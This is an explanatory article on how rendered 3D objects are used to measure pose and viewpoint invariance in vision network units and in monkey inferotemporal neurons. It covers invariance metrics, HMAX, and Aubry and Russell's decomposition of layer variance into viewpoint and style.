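# Measuring the pose and viewpoint invariance of vision units with rendered 3D objects

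## What it means for a unit to be invariant to viewpoint, and how rendered objects test it

A visual system is viewpoint invariant if its response to an object stays the same when the direction of view changes. In an artificial neural network for images, the whole network can be invariant, for example by outputting the label "chair" for a chair seen from the front and from behind. A single unit, meaning one artificial neuron in the network, can also be invariant if its output stays constant as the chair turns. To test for invariance, researchers render a 3D model of an object at many angles, positions and sizes, pass the images through the network, and record how its units and layers respond. They mainly use these experiments to study how much invariance grows from the first layers to the last, and how much of it comes from the training images.

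Neuroscientists study the same problem in the brain. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, treat invariance as the central problem of recognition, because an object almost never produces the same image twice. Its position, distance, pose, lighting and surroundings vary, and the visual system has to give all the resulting images the same label without giving that label to other objects.

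### Units, layers and activations

An image network consists of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the previous layer. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a map of activations called a channel. A layer with C channels of height H and width W has H × W × C activations, and "unit" can mean either one position in a channel or the whole channel, whose activation is usually the average over its positions.

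Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) point out in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* that when an object moves to the right in the picture, the pattern in every channel moves with it, apart from effects of the border and coarse sampling. The activation at one position therefore changes, while the channel's average hardly does. Averaging makes the measurement nearly invariant to the object's position, but nothing in the architecture makes it similarly invariant when the object turns.

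A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and updates all the tokens together in each layer. It has no obvious counterpart of a neuron. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) treats every entry of every token as a neuron, which gives up to 197 × 768, or about 151,000, candidates. *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026), a study of how vision transformers respond to the orientation of stripes, uses three definitions of a unit: a token entry, a neuron in the small network inside each layer, and a feature of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few active components). It does not rely on token entries alone because one could rotate the axes of the token space without changing what the network computes, so there is no special reason to treat a single entry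 as a unit.

### Invariance and equivariance

Let *f*(*x*) be the activation of a unit, or the whole list of activations of a layer, for an image *x*, and let *g* be a transformation. Then *f* is invariant to *g* if, for every *x*,

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*),

and equivariant to *g* if there is a map *g′* such that, for every *x*,

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g′*(*f*(*x*)).

Invariance is the special case in which *g′* changes nothing. The sliding pattern in a convolutional layer is equivariant, because when *g* moves the picture, *g′* moves the map of activations. Lenc and Vedaldi also want *g′* to be simple, for instance linear. Without that condition the definition excludes very little, because if the image can be reconstructed from the activations, *g′* can consist of reconstructing the image, transforming it, and computing the activations again.

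Four transformations matter here. Translation moves the object in the picture, rescaling changes its size, and rotation in the image plane turns the picture. Apart from effects at the borders and on resolution, these three only rearrange what the picture already contains. The fourth, rotation in depth, brings new surfaces into view and hides others, and the original picture doesn't determine what the new surfaces look like. For example, a mug with its handle hidden behind it can look the same as a cup without a handle, but the two look different after half a turn. So for rotation in depth, *g* must act on the object or the camera, not on the image.

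Let *I*(*o*, *θ*) be the picture of object *o* from azimuth *θ*, the angle around the object (elevation is the angle above or below it). Invariance to azimuth means that *f*(*I*(*o*, *θ*)) is the same for every *θ*. Equivariance means that the same map takes the activations at *θ* to those at *θ* + Δ for every object. Such a map can usually be only approximate, because the picture at *θ* doesn't show the surfaces that come into view at *θ* + Δ.

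Evidence from monkeys is a reason to test invariance to each transformation separately. *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons* compares these invariances in inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognizing objects. For small changes, invariance to size, position, rotation and view was equally strong. For larger changes, between 80 and 110 milliseconds after the image appeared, invariance to size and position was stronger than invariance to rotation and view. A network that handles changes in position well may likewise do badly with rotation in depth.

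Complete invariance is not always desirable. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) notes that a representation has to preserve some cues to pose to distinguish a rotated object from its mirror image.

### The test, step by step

In *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, Aubry and Russell (2015) used computer-aided design (CAD) models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds, including 1,261 chairs. They aligned the models by hand so that they all faced the same way. Without this alignment, azimuth 0° would mean the front of one chair and the side of another.

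Next they held constant the factors they did not want to study, using matte surfaces, unchanging lighting, and a camera at a fixed distance and an elevation of 10°. Then they varied one factor on a grid, which for azimuth meant 36 angles, one every 10°. Separate series covered 36 positions in the picture, 40 sizes and 36 positions of the light, all with the object in frontal view. They passed each picture through a trained network and recorded the activations of chosen layers.

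Aubry and Russell went on to divide each layer's variance between viewpoint and the style of the object. For a single unit there is a simpler next step, which is to plot its activation against azimuth. The result is a tuning curve. Suppose that a researcher renders one chair from five azimuths and records two units (the numbers are invented):

| Azimuth | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
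| Unit A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Unit B | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Unit A is view-tuned. It responds most to the chair from the side and less as the chair turns away. The width of its curve, measured as the angle at which the activation has fallen to half its peak, is about 29° by linear interpolation between the points. Unit B's response is nearly flat. The variance across the five views is 0.655 for A and 0.005 for B, so B is much closer to invariant, at least for this chair and these angles. Five views are too few for a real test, though, because a unit that responds only between 50° and 80° would show zeros throughout the table.

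### Flat curves and silent units

A unit that outputs the same value for every picture satisfies *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) perfectly, but it doesn't help recognize a chair. A flat tuning curve therefore shows useful invariance only if the unit is also selective, meaning it responds more to some objects than to others.

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, built this requirement into their score. They counted a unit as firing when its output exceeded a threshold, which they set for each unit so that it fired for about 1% of random inputs. Then they took inputs that drive the unit close to its maximum, transformed them slightly, and measured how often the unit still fired. The score is the firing rate on these transformed inputs divided by the firing rate on random inputs. A unit that fires for 1% of random inputs and every transformed input scores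 100, and a unit that fires for everything scores 1.

A ratio of variances also measures invariance, but without a threshold. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, compute a unit's variance across transformations for each sample and average over the samples. They then divide this average by the unit's variance across samples, computed for each transformation and averaged over the transformations. A ratio of zero means complete invariance, and they interpret values below 1 as approximate invariance. For a dead unit, both variances are zero and the ratio is undefined, so they set it to 1 as a compromise.

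If the second sample is a mug, and the invented units A and B both respond to it with 0.1 from every angle, unit B scores about 0.006. A third unit, C, has the same curve as B for the chair, but its activations for the mug are 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0. It is just as flat as B but scores 1.25, because it barely distinguishes the two objects. Both scores are appropriate. But unit A scores about 0.85, which would count as approximately invariant although its curve has a sharp peak. Its large response to the side of the chair raises the variance between objects as well as the variance between views. Quiroga and colleagues interpret the ratio only in relative terms, and it seems wise to look at the tuning curves too before calling a unit invariant.

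### An invariant readout without invariant units

The classifier at the end of a network typically computes a weighted sum of activations for each label. This sum can be invariant even if none of the individual units is. For example, three units might respond to the chair but never to the mug, with activations of 1 at azimuths of 0°, 90° and 180° respectively, 0.5 at 45° from their peaks and 0 beyond that. At each of the five azimuths in the table, their activations sum to 1 for the chair and 0 for the mug, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two objects without error, even though each unit is strongly view-tuned. The chair's pose can also be recovered from the three activations, since 0.5, 0.5 and 0 occur only at 45°, whereas three invariant units would give the same activations at every azimuth.

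DiCarlo and colleagues argue that individual neurons in IT cortex do not need to be invariant, and that what matters in a single neuron is "tolerance", the ability to keep its preferences among objects over a limited range of change. In their geometric account, each view of an object is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and all the views together form a surface, the object's manifold. The manifolds of different objects are tangled together in the early stages of vision. In the later stages they are flatter and further apart, so a hyperplane, the boundary drawn by a weighted sum with a threshold, can separate them. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* uses this idea to measure a layer by the largest number of objects that a hyperplane can classify with high probability.

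In *What response properties do individual neurons need to underlie position and clutter "invariant" object recognition?* (2009), Li, Cox and colleagues recorded 68 IT neurons in two macaques that viewed a star, a triangle and a cross at three positions, alone or together. Linear classifiers could identify which shapes were present regardless of position. The researchers then simulated many populations of neurons with different properties to find out which properties the classifiers needed. The neurons did not need to respond equally strongly at every position, and doing so could even do harm, because it discards information about where each object is. They did need to keep their rank order, so a neuron that responds more to the star than to the triangle at one position has to do so at the others. The study varied position and clutter, so applying its result to rotation in depth is an extrapolation,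 but a linear classifier computes a weighted sum of responses in either case.

A network's accuracy on turned objects is therefore poor evidence about its units. Probes, which are new classifiers trained on a layer's activations, have a different weakness, since they may succeed by using simple cues in the image. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, trained linear probes to read the viewing direction from eight vision models with fixed weights. The error was only a few degrees on new scenes along familiar camera paths, so these models do not discard viewpoint. But a small network given only measurements of outlines and shadows did equally well there. Their results differed only at camera positions well outside the range used for fitting, where the small network's error rose to 63° while the error of the probes on seven of the eight models stayed within 6–8°.

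### What rendering gives and what it costs

The main advantage of rendering is that it lets experimenters control each property of a scene independently. Ding's scenes contain two spheres, and as the camera moves around them, the renderer adjusts its focal length and orientation to keep the centres of both spheres on the same pixels. This prevents a probe from reading the direction off the layout of the picture. Such a series would be very hard to take with a real camera. Goodfellow and colleagues used video of natural scenes for part of their tests, and their clips of rotation in the image plane, made by turning a camera by hand, also contained small amounts of other movement.

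Rendering also makes it easy to produce many images. ETH-80, a collection of photographs with controlled viewpoints, has 80 objects with 41 views each, or 3,280 pictures. Aubry and Russell's chairs alone, rendered at 36 azimuths, give more than 45,000, and a finer grid of angles takes only more computing time. The variety of shapes matters as much as the number of angles, since a curve measured on one chair may reflect something peculiar to that chair.

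A matte chair rendered under fixed light looks unlike the photographs most networks train on. If a unit stops responding when the chair turns, the cause may be the angle alone or the angle combined with the unfamiliar appearance. When Aubry and Russell checked their analysis on the ETH-80 photographs, the differences between layers went in the same direction but were weaker. Ding's results give a stronger reason for caution. In scenes with simple shapes, each model encoded viewing direction in a single plane of its activation space, shared by all the scenes, but with scanned household objects, each pair of objects had its own plane.

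The other drawback is that a rendered test covers only the transformations the experimenter chose. Goodfellow and colleagues turned to video partly because it is hard to generate synthetic images that vary systematically in many respects at once. If the elevation is fixed at 10°, a flat tuning curve over azimuth does not show how the unit responds when the camera looks down on the chair from above.

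## View-tuned cells in monkey cortex and the first model of them

Long before deep networks became common, neuroscientists tested single cells in monkeys with rendered objects to decide between two theories of how the brain recognizes an object from different angles. In one theory, the brain stores a three-dimensional description of the object, so the viewing angle should make little difference. In the other, it stores a few two-dimensional views and compares each new image with them. A cell that takes part in a three-dimensional description should have a flat tuning curve for its object across viewing angles, whereas a cell that stores a view should have a peak at that view.

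### Unfamiliar objects and trained monkeys

Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio (1995), in *Shape representation in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys*, recorded such cells in two macaques. Earlier experiments had often used faces, which a monkey has already seen from every side, so the researchers generated objects that the animals could not have seen before. Some were wires that looked like bent paperclips, and others were "amoebas", spheres with random bumps and dimples. All the wires have the same kind of parts, and so do all the amoebas, so a monkey has to recognize each object by the arrangement of its parts.

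Each round began with a target object, which rocked 15° to either side of a fixed view for two to four seconds to reveal its three-dimensional shape. The monkey then saw up to ten still pictures. It pressed the right lever if a picture showed the target from any angle and the left lever if it showed a different object, called a distractor. A session used 30 views of the target, 12° apart, and between 60 and 120 distractors. The monkeys took about four months to learn to transfer the task to new objects of the same class, and each completed more than 750,000 trials.

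Almost all the recordings used objects that the monkeys could already recognize from every angle. They responded correctly over 95% of the time to every view of the target and gave false alarms under 5% of the time for every distractor. Because their behaviour was close to view invariant, the experiment could test whether the cells underlying it were too.

### Sixty-one tuned cells and three invariant ones

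Of 970 recorded IT cells, 796 responded to some visual stimulus, and 93 of these responded selectively to some views of one target. Logothetis and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve to each cell's response against angle. They counted a cell as view-tuned if it responded significantly more to the views within two standard deviations of its peak than to any distractor, and 61 cells met this criterion. Only three cells responded to a particular object from every angle, and even the least effective view of that object drove them more than the most effective distractor did.

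Five of the 61 cells had two peaks, 180° apart. This happened only with wires that had very little self-occlusion, so their front and back views were almost mirror images.

The average standard deviation of the fitted curves was 28.9° for wires and 29.1° for amoebas. For a Gaussian of this width, the response above baseline falls to half about 34° from the preferred view. The widths varied a good deal from cell to cell. *Spatial Reference Frames for Object Recognition* (Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio, 1995), which describes the same recordings, reports that they had a standard deviation of 12.7° across the 41 cells tuned to wires and 10.6° across the 20 tuned to amoebas.

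The evidence on size and position comes from only nine view-tuned cells. All nine tolerated changes in size, but only three also tolerated changes in position. One cell responded equally strongly whether the wire covered 1° or 6° of visual angle (a degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length). It also tolerated shifts of less than 2°, but barely responded when the wire was 7.5° from the centre of gaze.

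Eight of the 11 cells tested changed their response when the object was rotated in the image plane, although this rotation neither hides nor reveals any part of the object. One cell was invariant. The monkeys' performance also depended on the angle of these rotations at first, but it often became nearly invariant within a few sessions without feedback. With rotation in depth, performance hardly changed over as many as 15 sessions.

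A cell might appear tuned to a view when it actually responds to one simple feature visible only from that view. For example, all the effective views for one cell contained an inverted V. But several distractors contained one too, and the cell responded much less to them. Logothetis and colleagues take this as evidence that the cell needed a particular arrangement of features, but they concede that the argument is qualitative and that a simpler combination of features might still explain the tuning.

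They also suggest that training shaped the cells. In the monkey that did 90% of its trials with wires, 133 cells preferred wires and 19 responded only to amoebas. In the other monkey, which did 62% of its trials with wires, 36 preferred wires and 39 responded only to amoebas. The difference between the monkeys fits this suggestion, but with only two animals, it could have other causes.

### How view-tuned units combine

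The experiment grew out of a small artificial network that recognizes an object by interpolating between stored views. Each of its units stores one view, *Tᵢ*, as a list of image features. For a new picture with features *V*, the network computes

*F*(*V*) = Σᵢ *cᵢ* exp(−‖*V* − *Tᵢ*‖²),

where ‖*V* − *Tᵢ*‖ is the distance between the new picture and the stored view, and *cᵢ* is a weight. Each unit is view-tuned, but as with the three chair units described earlier, the sum *F* can be almost invariant.

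The tuning widths measured in the monkeys allow an estimate of how many views this takes. Suppose each unit has a Gaussian tuning curve over angle with a standard deviation of 29°, a peak of 1 and a weight of 1. The summed response of units at 0°, 60°, 120° and 180° stays between about 1.12 and 1.24 over the whole half-turn, whereas the response of a single unit at 0° falls to 0.008 by 90°. Halfway between their peaks, two units sum to 0.87 if they are 75° apart but only 0.04 if they are 160° apart.

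The monkeys' behaviour followed a similar pattern. Logothetis and colleagues describe earlier tests in which monkeys that knew two views of an object about 75° apart also recognized the views in between. When the two views were 160° apart, the monkeys recognized only views close to one or the other. Three to five views were usually enough to make recognition invariant to rotation around one axis.

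The responses of the three view-invariant cells could be the output of such a sum. Logothetis and colleagues propose that view-tuned cells converge on these cells. Booth and Rolls (1998) discuss a similar hypothesis, that the brain associates the outputs of neurons that respond to different views of the same individual. The recordings are compatible with this wiring but do not show which cells connect to which.

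### HMAX, layer by layer

The interpolation network does not explain how a view-tuned unit can be insensitive to the object's position and size. Riesenhuber and Poggio (1998), in *Just One View*, proposed a model that achieves this with two operations. In template matching, a unit responds more strongly the better its input fits a stored pattern. In maximum pooling, a unit outputs the largest of its inputs.

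Their first version had three layers. Schneider and Riesenhuber (2002), in *A Detailed Look at Scale and Translation Invariance*, describe the fuller version, called HMAX, which has five:

1. Small filters respond to bars in four orientations and twelve sizes, from 7 × 7 to 29 × 29 pixels. The model places a filter of every kind at every pixel and measures how well it matches the patch of the picture beneath it.
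2. Each unit in the next layer takes the maximum over a block of neighbouring filters with the same orientation and similar sizes. It might respond to a horizontal bar anywhere within a small area, for instance.
3. Units in the third layer look for combinations of bars. Each receives input from a 2 × 2 square of pooling units and responds most when all four are fully active. Since each of the four can have any of four orientations, there are 4⁴ = 256 kinds of combination.
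4. The fourth layer has one unit for each combination. It takes the maximum over all positions and sizes, so it registers how strongly the combination is present but not where.
5. View-tuned units compare the resulting list of 256 activations, *o*, with a stored list *w*. Their activation is exp(−‖*o* − *w*‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how narrow the tuning is.

Only the last step involves learning. To create a view-tuned unit, the researchers show the model one picture of an object and store the resulting activations as *w*. They set the filters and the pooling by hand, so none of the tolerance in the first four layers comes from training images.

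### Why one view is enough for position and size

Suppose three neighbouring filters each detect a horizontal bar. A bar under the middle filter might give activations of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. If the bar moves to the right, the activations might become 0, 0.1 and 0.9. The maximum is 0.9 both times, so the next layer receives the same number. When this happens throughout the network, a shifted picture produces nearly the same list *o* as the original, and a unit that has stored one picture responds to both.

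A sum would handle this small shift almost as well, giving 1.1 and then 1.0, but changes in size affect it more. If a larger bar covers all three filters and produces 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, the sum rises to 2.5 while the maximum stays at 0.9. When Riesenhuber and Poggio replaced the maximum with a sum in their simulations, tolerance to position and to rotation in depth decreased significantly, and tolerance to size disappeared.

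Pooling can't do the same for rotation in depth. A horizontal bar that moves is still a horizontal bar, so the same pool of filters works for every object. But how a feature changes when an object rotates depends on the object's three-dimensional shape. Two wires may show the same bend in one picture, but if one bend lies flat and the other points towards the viewer, the same rotation changes them differently, and no fixed pool of filters covers both. The view-tuned unit still responds over a limited range of rotation because the features change gradually. Beyond that range, the model has to store more views and combine them.

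Riesenhuber and Poggio tested this with 21 wire objects, giving each a unit tuned to one view. They counted a unit as invariant over the range in which it responded more strongly to its target than to any of 60 distractors. The average ranges were 35° of rotation in depth, 2.9 octaves of size (an octave is a doubling) and ±1.8° of position. For the monkeys' neurons they give 30°, 2 octaves and ±2°, citing a personal communication from Logothetis. The 30° range is defined by comparison with distractors, so it is a different measure from the 29° standard deviation of the tuning curves.

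The agreement is impressive for a model with ten kinds of hand-picked features, the first set they tried. But they built the model to explain these same data, so the agreement shows only that the mechanism could work, not that the brain uses it.

Riesenhuber and Poggio also read the recordings as evidence of what a monkey's cells can do after training on a single view. This is doubtful for rotation in depth, because Logothetis and colleagues recorded almost all their data with objects the monkeys had learned from several views or with feedback on every view. The unit in the model, however, has stored only one picture.

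Schneider and Riesenhuber later found that the model's tolerance to position is imperfect. A view-tuned unit's response rises and falls as the object moves across the picture, because neighbouring pools sample it at intervals. With the standard settings, the pools in the four groups of filter sizes start every 2, 3, 5 and 6 pixels, so the pattern repeats every 30 pixels, their lowest common multiple. They also found that the range of sizes a unit tolerates depends on the kind of object, and can be quite different for cars and wires. The same problem arises with real neurons, since experimenters usually map a cell's tolerance with a single type of object, and the result may not hold for others.

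### Wires are an extreme case

The image of a wire changes drastically as it turns, much more than that of most natural objects. Ratan Murty and Arun (2015), in *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, suggest that this explains why some studies found view-specific cells and others found invariant ones. They recorded 111 IT neurons in two monkeys that had never seen the test images. The images showed 45 animals and man-made objects, each in profile and turned by roughly 45°. The correlation between a neuron's responses to the 45 profiles and its responses to the 45 turned views was significant for 84 neurons.

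This result is compatible with the narrow tuning curves for wires, partly because the measures differ. A Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 29° drops to 30% of its height at 45° from its peak. But if a neuron's responses to all objects dropped by the same proportion, the correlation would still be perfect. A correlation across objects measures whether the neuron keeps its preferences, which Li and colleagues found a linear classifier needs.

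Part of the invariance may already be in the picture. A wine glass looks the same from every azimuth, so even a single pixel is invariant to its rotation. To find out how much this contributes, Ratan Murty and Arun computed an index for each pair of objects,

(*O* − *V*) / (*O* + *V*),

where *O* is the change from one object to the other and *V* is the change from one view to the other. The index averaged 0.09 for the pixels and 0.34 for the neurons, so the neurons had added invariance of their own. They added it over time. For objects that become much narrower as they turn, such as a motorbike, information about the view peaked 80 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Information about which object was present at a given view peaked 20 milliseconds later, and information about the object that carried over from one view to the other peaked another 40 milliseconds after that.

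### Comparing size, position and rotation fairly

We can't tell from the nine cells of 1995 or the ranges of the HMAX units which invariance is harder to achieve, because there is no obvious way to compare 35° of rotation with 2.9 octaves of size. The choice of stimuli would affect any such comparison. If an experimenter moves an object slightly and turns it a lot, the response will probably change more with the turn, and the neuron will appear more invariant to position, but the same neuron could appear more invariant to rotation if the shift is large and the turn is small.

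In *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons* (2017), Ratan Murty and Arun dealt with this by matching transformations by how much they changed the image. They rendered ten objects (a camel, a cow, a deer, a dog, four cars, a motorbike and a shoe) on a black background. Starting from the view in which each object was longest, they turned it in depth by 30° and by 75°. For each turn, they summed the absolute pixel-by-pixel differences in brightness between the old and new pictures. Then they moved, shrank or rotated the original picture until the result differed from the original by the same total.

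They recorded 127 neurons, 83 in one monkey and 44 in the other, while the animals simply kept their gaze on a dot. As before, they measured invariance as the correlation between a neuron's responses to the original pictures and to the changed ones, now across ten objects. The table gives the average changes and the number of neurons with a significant correlation.

| | Size | Position | Rotation in the image plane | Rotation in depth |
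|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller change | × 0.87 | 0.9° of visual angle | 11° | 30° |
| Neurons (of 127) | 51 | 54 | 63 | 51 |
| Larger change | × 0.71 | 2.7° of visual angle | 40° | 75° |
| Neurons (of 127) | 51 | 57 | 38 | 35 |

The first and third rows show that comparing a shift of 0.9° with a turn of 75° would unfairly favor position, because the shift changes the image only as much as a turn of 30° does. At the larger level, size and position also have an advantage over rotation in the image plane, so the difficulty can't lie only in surfaces coming into view or disappearing.

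The researchers also trained linear classifiers to identify the objects from the neurons' responses to the original pictures and tested them on the changed ones. For the larger changes, accuracy was again lower for both rotations. Accuracy also depended on which objects the classifiers had to tell apart. With four dissimilar objects, it was 82% after a change in size and 43% after rotation in depth. With the four cars, it was 43% and 29%. Guessing would give 25% in both cases.

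The evidence on timing is weaker. Classification accuracy peaked at 100 milliseconds for size, at 120 for position, and later still for the two rotations. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the neurons, accuracy for rotation in depth peaked later than for size in 96% of the samples and later than for position in 84%. But for the correlations of single neurons, the differences in peak time were not significant, and for the four cars alone, rotation in the image plane peaked first. It is reasonable to say that size and position come before rotation for the whole set of objects, but this order does not hold for every group.

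The different invariances tended to occur in the same neurons. For the smaller changes, the correlation between a neuron's invariance to position and its invariance to rotation in the image plane was 0.53. This makes it unlikely that a separate group of cells handles each transformation.

Ratan Murty and Arun acknowledge that the early visual system might register a shift and a turn quite differently even if both change the pixels by the same total. They therefore applied the same invariance measure to the raw pixels, to a model of the first visual area of the cortex, and to an early layer of a deep network. Invariance was low in all three, and the transformations ranked in a different order than in IT cortex, so the neurons' order does not simply come from the image or from early processing.

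A late layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of trained weights, did show the same order. Across about 100,000 units in this layer, invariance to size and position was stronger than invariance to either kind of rotation. That count suggests that each unit was a single position in a channel rather than a channel average. The layer was in the network's fifth and last group of convolutional layers. The researchers chose it because its responses to the original pictures best matched those of the IT neurons, but the later layers gave similar results.

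Earlier modelling studies had also found tolerance to size and position in early layers and tolerance to view only in later ones, but they did not equate how much each transformation changed the image. Ratan Murty and Arun did, so their result is better evidence, though it comes from a single trained network, VGG-16. They did not test an untrained version, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of the architecture, in which convolution and pooling already favour tolerance to position.

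## How much of each layer's response depends on viewpoint: a 2015 study with CAD models

Finding out whether invariance grows with depth requires measuring several layers of a network in the same way, as Aubry and Russell did with their aligned CAD models. For each layer, they calculated how much of the variation in activations came from the viewpoint and how much from the choice of CAD model, which they call style (two chairs of different shapes, for example, are two styles).

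The models came from ModelNet, a database of 3D objects. Besides the chairs, they included 701 sofas, 485 cars, 258 beds and 191 toilets. Each experiment varied style together with one other factor, so every chair appeared at every azimuth in one experiment, at every position in another, and at every size in a third.

Aubry and Russell passed these pictures through three trained networks. AlexNet won a 2012 competition to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Places has the same architecture but was trained on images of scenes. The third network, which they call VGG, was trained to classify objects, as AlexNet was, but it is not the VGG-16 that Ratan Murty and Arun used.

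The comparison covers three layers near the end of each network. Pool5 is the last layer whose units correspond to positions in the picture. In the next two layers, fc6 and fc7, each unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. The output layer follows fc7 and has one unit for each label.

### Splitting the variance

Let *F*(*s*, *v*) be a unit's activation for style *s* from view *v*, minus its average over all the pictures. Aubry and Russell split it into three parts:

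- *S*(*s*), the average of *F*(*s*, *v*) over all views, which depends only on the style;
- *V*(*v*), the average of *F*(*s*, *v*) over all styles, which depends only on the view;
- *R*(*s*, *v*) = *F*(*s*, *v*) − *S*(*s*) − *V*(*v*), the residual.

The variances of the three parts add up to the total:

var(*F*) = var(*S*) + var(*V*) + var(*R*).

This works because the cross terms vanish when we square *S* + *V* + *R* and average over all the pictures. The average of *S* × *V* is the average of *S* times the average of *V*, and both are zero. For any one style, *R* averages to zero over the views, so the average of *S* × *R* is zero. *R* also averages to zero over the styles for any one view, so the average of *V* × *R* is zero too. This requires a picture of every style from every view, which rendering provides.

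For example, suppose that a unit responds to two styles from two views as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | View 1 | View 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Style B | −2 | −4 | −3 |
| Average | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The total variance is (36 + 0 + 4 + 16) / 4 = 14. The style averages are 3 and −3, with a variance of 9, and the viewpoint averages are 2 and −2, with a variance of 4. Subtracting the matching style and viewpoint averages from each activation leaves residuals of 1, −1, −1 and 1, with a variance of 1. So style accounts for 64% of the variance, viewpoint for 29% and the residual for 7%.

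The residual also depends on the view. Turning the object from view 1 to view 2 lowers the activation by 6 for style A but only by 2 for style B. The viewpoint part contains the average drop of 4, and the residual contains each style's departure from that average. The variance across views is 9 for style A and 1 for style B. The average, 5, is the sum of the viewpoint and residual parts. The viewpoint share therefore measures only the average effect of turning across styles. It could be zero in a layer that responds strongly to every turn, if the effects on different styles cancelled out.

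The variance ratio of Quiroga and colleagues, by contrast, includes the residual in both the numerator and the denominator. For this unit, the ratio is (4 + 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.5.

A layer's variance is the sum of the variances of its units. Units whose activations vary a lot therefore have more influence on the shares, and a low viewpoint share for the layer does not imply that any particular unit is invariant.

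### Viewpoint loses share and style gains it

The table shows the results, averaged over the five kinds of object.

| Network | Part of the variance | pool5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Viewpoint | 26.4% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| | Style | 28.2% | 40.3% | 49.4% |
| | Residual | 45.0% | 40.3% | 35.0% |
| Places | Viewpoint | 26.8% | 21.4% | 17.8% |
| | Style | 26.8% | 39.1% | 49.4% |
| | Residual | 46.8% | 39.5% | 32.9% |
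| VGG | Viewpoint | 21.2% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| | Style | 26.4% | 44.3% | 56.2% |
| | Residual | 52.4% | 39.3% | 31.5% |

The published pool5 viewpoint shares for AlexNet (26.4%) and Places (26.8%) seem to be swapped. The pool5 columns add up to 99.6% for AlexNet and 100.4% for Places, and swapping the two shares would bring both to 100%. The detailed results that Aubry and Russell released in *Supplementary material for ICCV submission 667* also average to 26.8% for AlexNet and 26.4% for Places. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

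In all three networks, the viewpoint share falls from each layer to the next and the style share rises. Aubry and Russell conclude that the later layers are more invariant to viewpoint. The residual also shrinks, so the activations in later layers are closer to a sum of a style part and a viewpoint part. In the conference version of the paper, they report that the residual also shrinks progressively through GoogLeNet, another network for classifying images.

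### Most of the fall comes from position

"Viewpoint" in these results is an average over rotation, position and size. Only the rotation experiment changes the direction from which the camera sees the object. The supplementary results make it possible to separate the three. For AlexNet, averaging over the five kinds of object gives:

| Share of variance due to | pool5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|
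| Rotation (azimuth) | 16.9% | 11.7% | 10.9% |
| Position | 42.2% | 29.2% | 18.7% |
| Size | 21.3% | 17.4% | 17.2% |

The share for position falls by 23.5 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for rotation and 4.1 for size. Position accounts for about 70% of the fall in the combined figure. Almost all the change for rotation happens between pool5 and fc6, with less than one point between fc6 and fc7.

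A simpler experiment shows the same trend for position. Aubry and Russell drew a small black rectangle of constant area at 36 positions and with 12 aspect ratios. In AlexNet, the share of variance due to position fell from 49.8% in pool5 to 33.9% in fc7, while the share due to aspect ratio rose from 9.5% to 37.0%.

Rotation looks more important once the residual is included. In AlexNet's rotation experiment, viewpoint and residual together make up 69% of the variance in pool5 and 52% in fc7, so about half of the variance in fc7 still comes from changes that occur when an object turns. The viewpoint share leaves out the changes that differ from one object to another, which are counted in the residual.

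AlexNet and Places have the same architecture, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the training images matter. They have little effect on the share due to rotation, which falls from 16.9% to 10.9% in AlexNet and from 16.3% to 12.2% in Places. The effect on colour is much larger. When Aubry and Russell varied the background colour together with the style, the share due to colour fell from 17.3% to 14.4% between pool5 and fc7 in AlexNet, but rose from 24.3% to 35.1% in Places. They suggest that colour is a better clue to the type of scene than to the type of object. But they tested only trained networks, so they couldn't measure how much of the trend for viewpoint would appear without training.

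In Aubry and Russell's check on the ETH-80 photographs, the share of AlexNet's response due to rotation was 35.4% in pool5, 30.2% in fc6 and 29.5% in fc7, while the share due to style rose from 21.6% to 30.5%. These changes are weaker than those in the combined figure for viewpoint. But the photographs vary only in rotation, and the fall of 5.9 points is almost the same as the 6.0-point fall for rotation in the rendered images. The relative fall is still smaller, about a sixth of the starting value compared with a third for the rendered images.

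### A smaller share does not mean a weaker response

The viewpoint share can fall because the viewpoint part shrinks or because another part grows. Suppose that in a later layer, the variance due to style in the worked example doubles from 9 to 18 and everything else stays the same. The total rises from 14 to 23, and the viewpoint share drops from 29% to 17%, but the average drop in activation from view 1 to view 2 is still 4. A researcher who saw only the shares might conclude that the unit had become less sensitive to viewpoint, when it had actually become more sensitive to style.

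Comparing absolute variances wouldn't resolve this either, because one layer may have larger activations than another. Some form of ratio is necessary, and the ratio of style to viewpoint is sensible for recognizing objects. If differences between chairs grow while differences between views stay constant, the chairs become easier to tell apart from any angle. The falling shares are good evidence for this relative invariance, but much weaker evidence that the network discards information about viewpoint.

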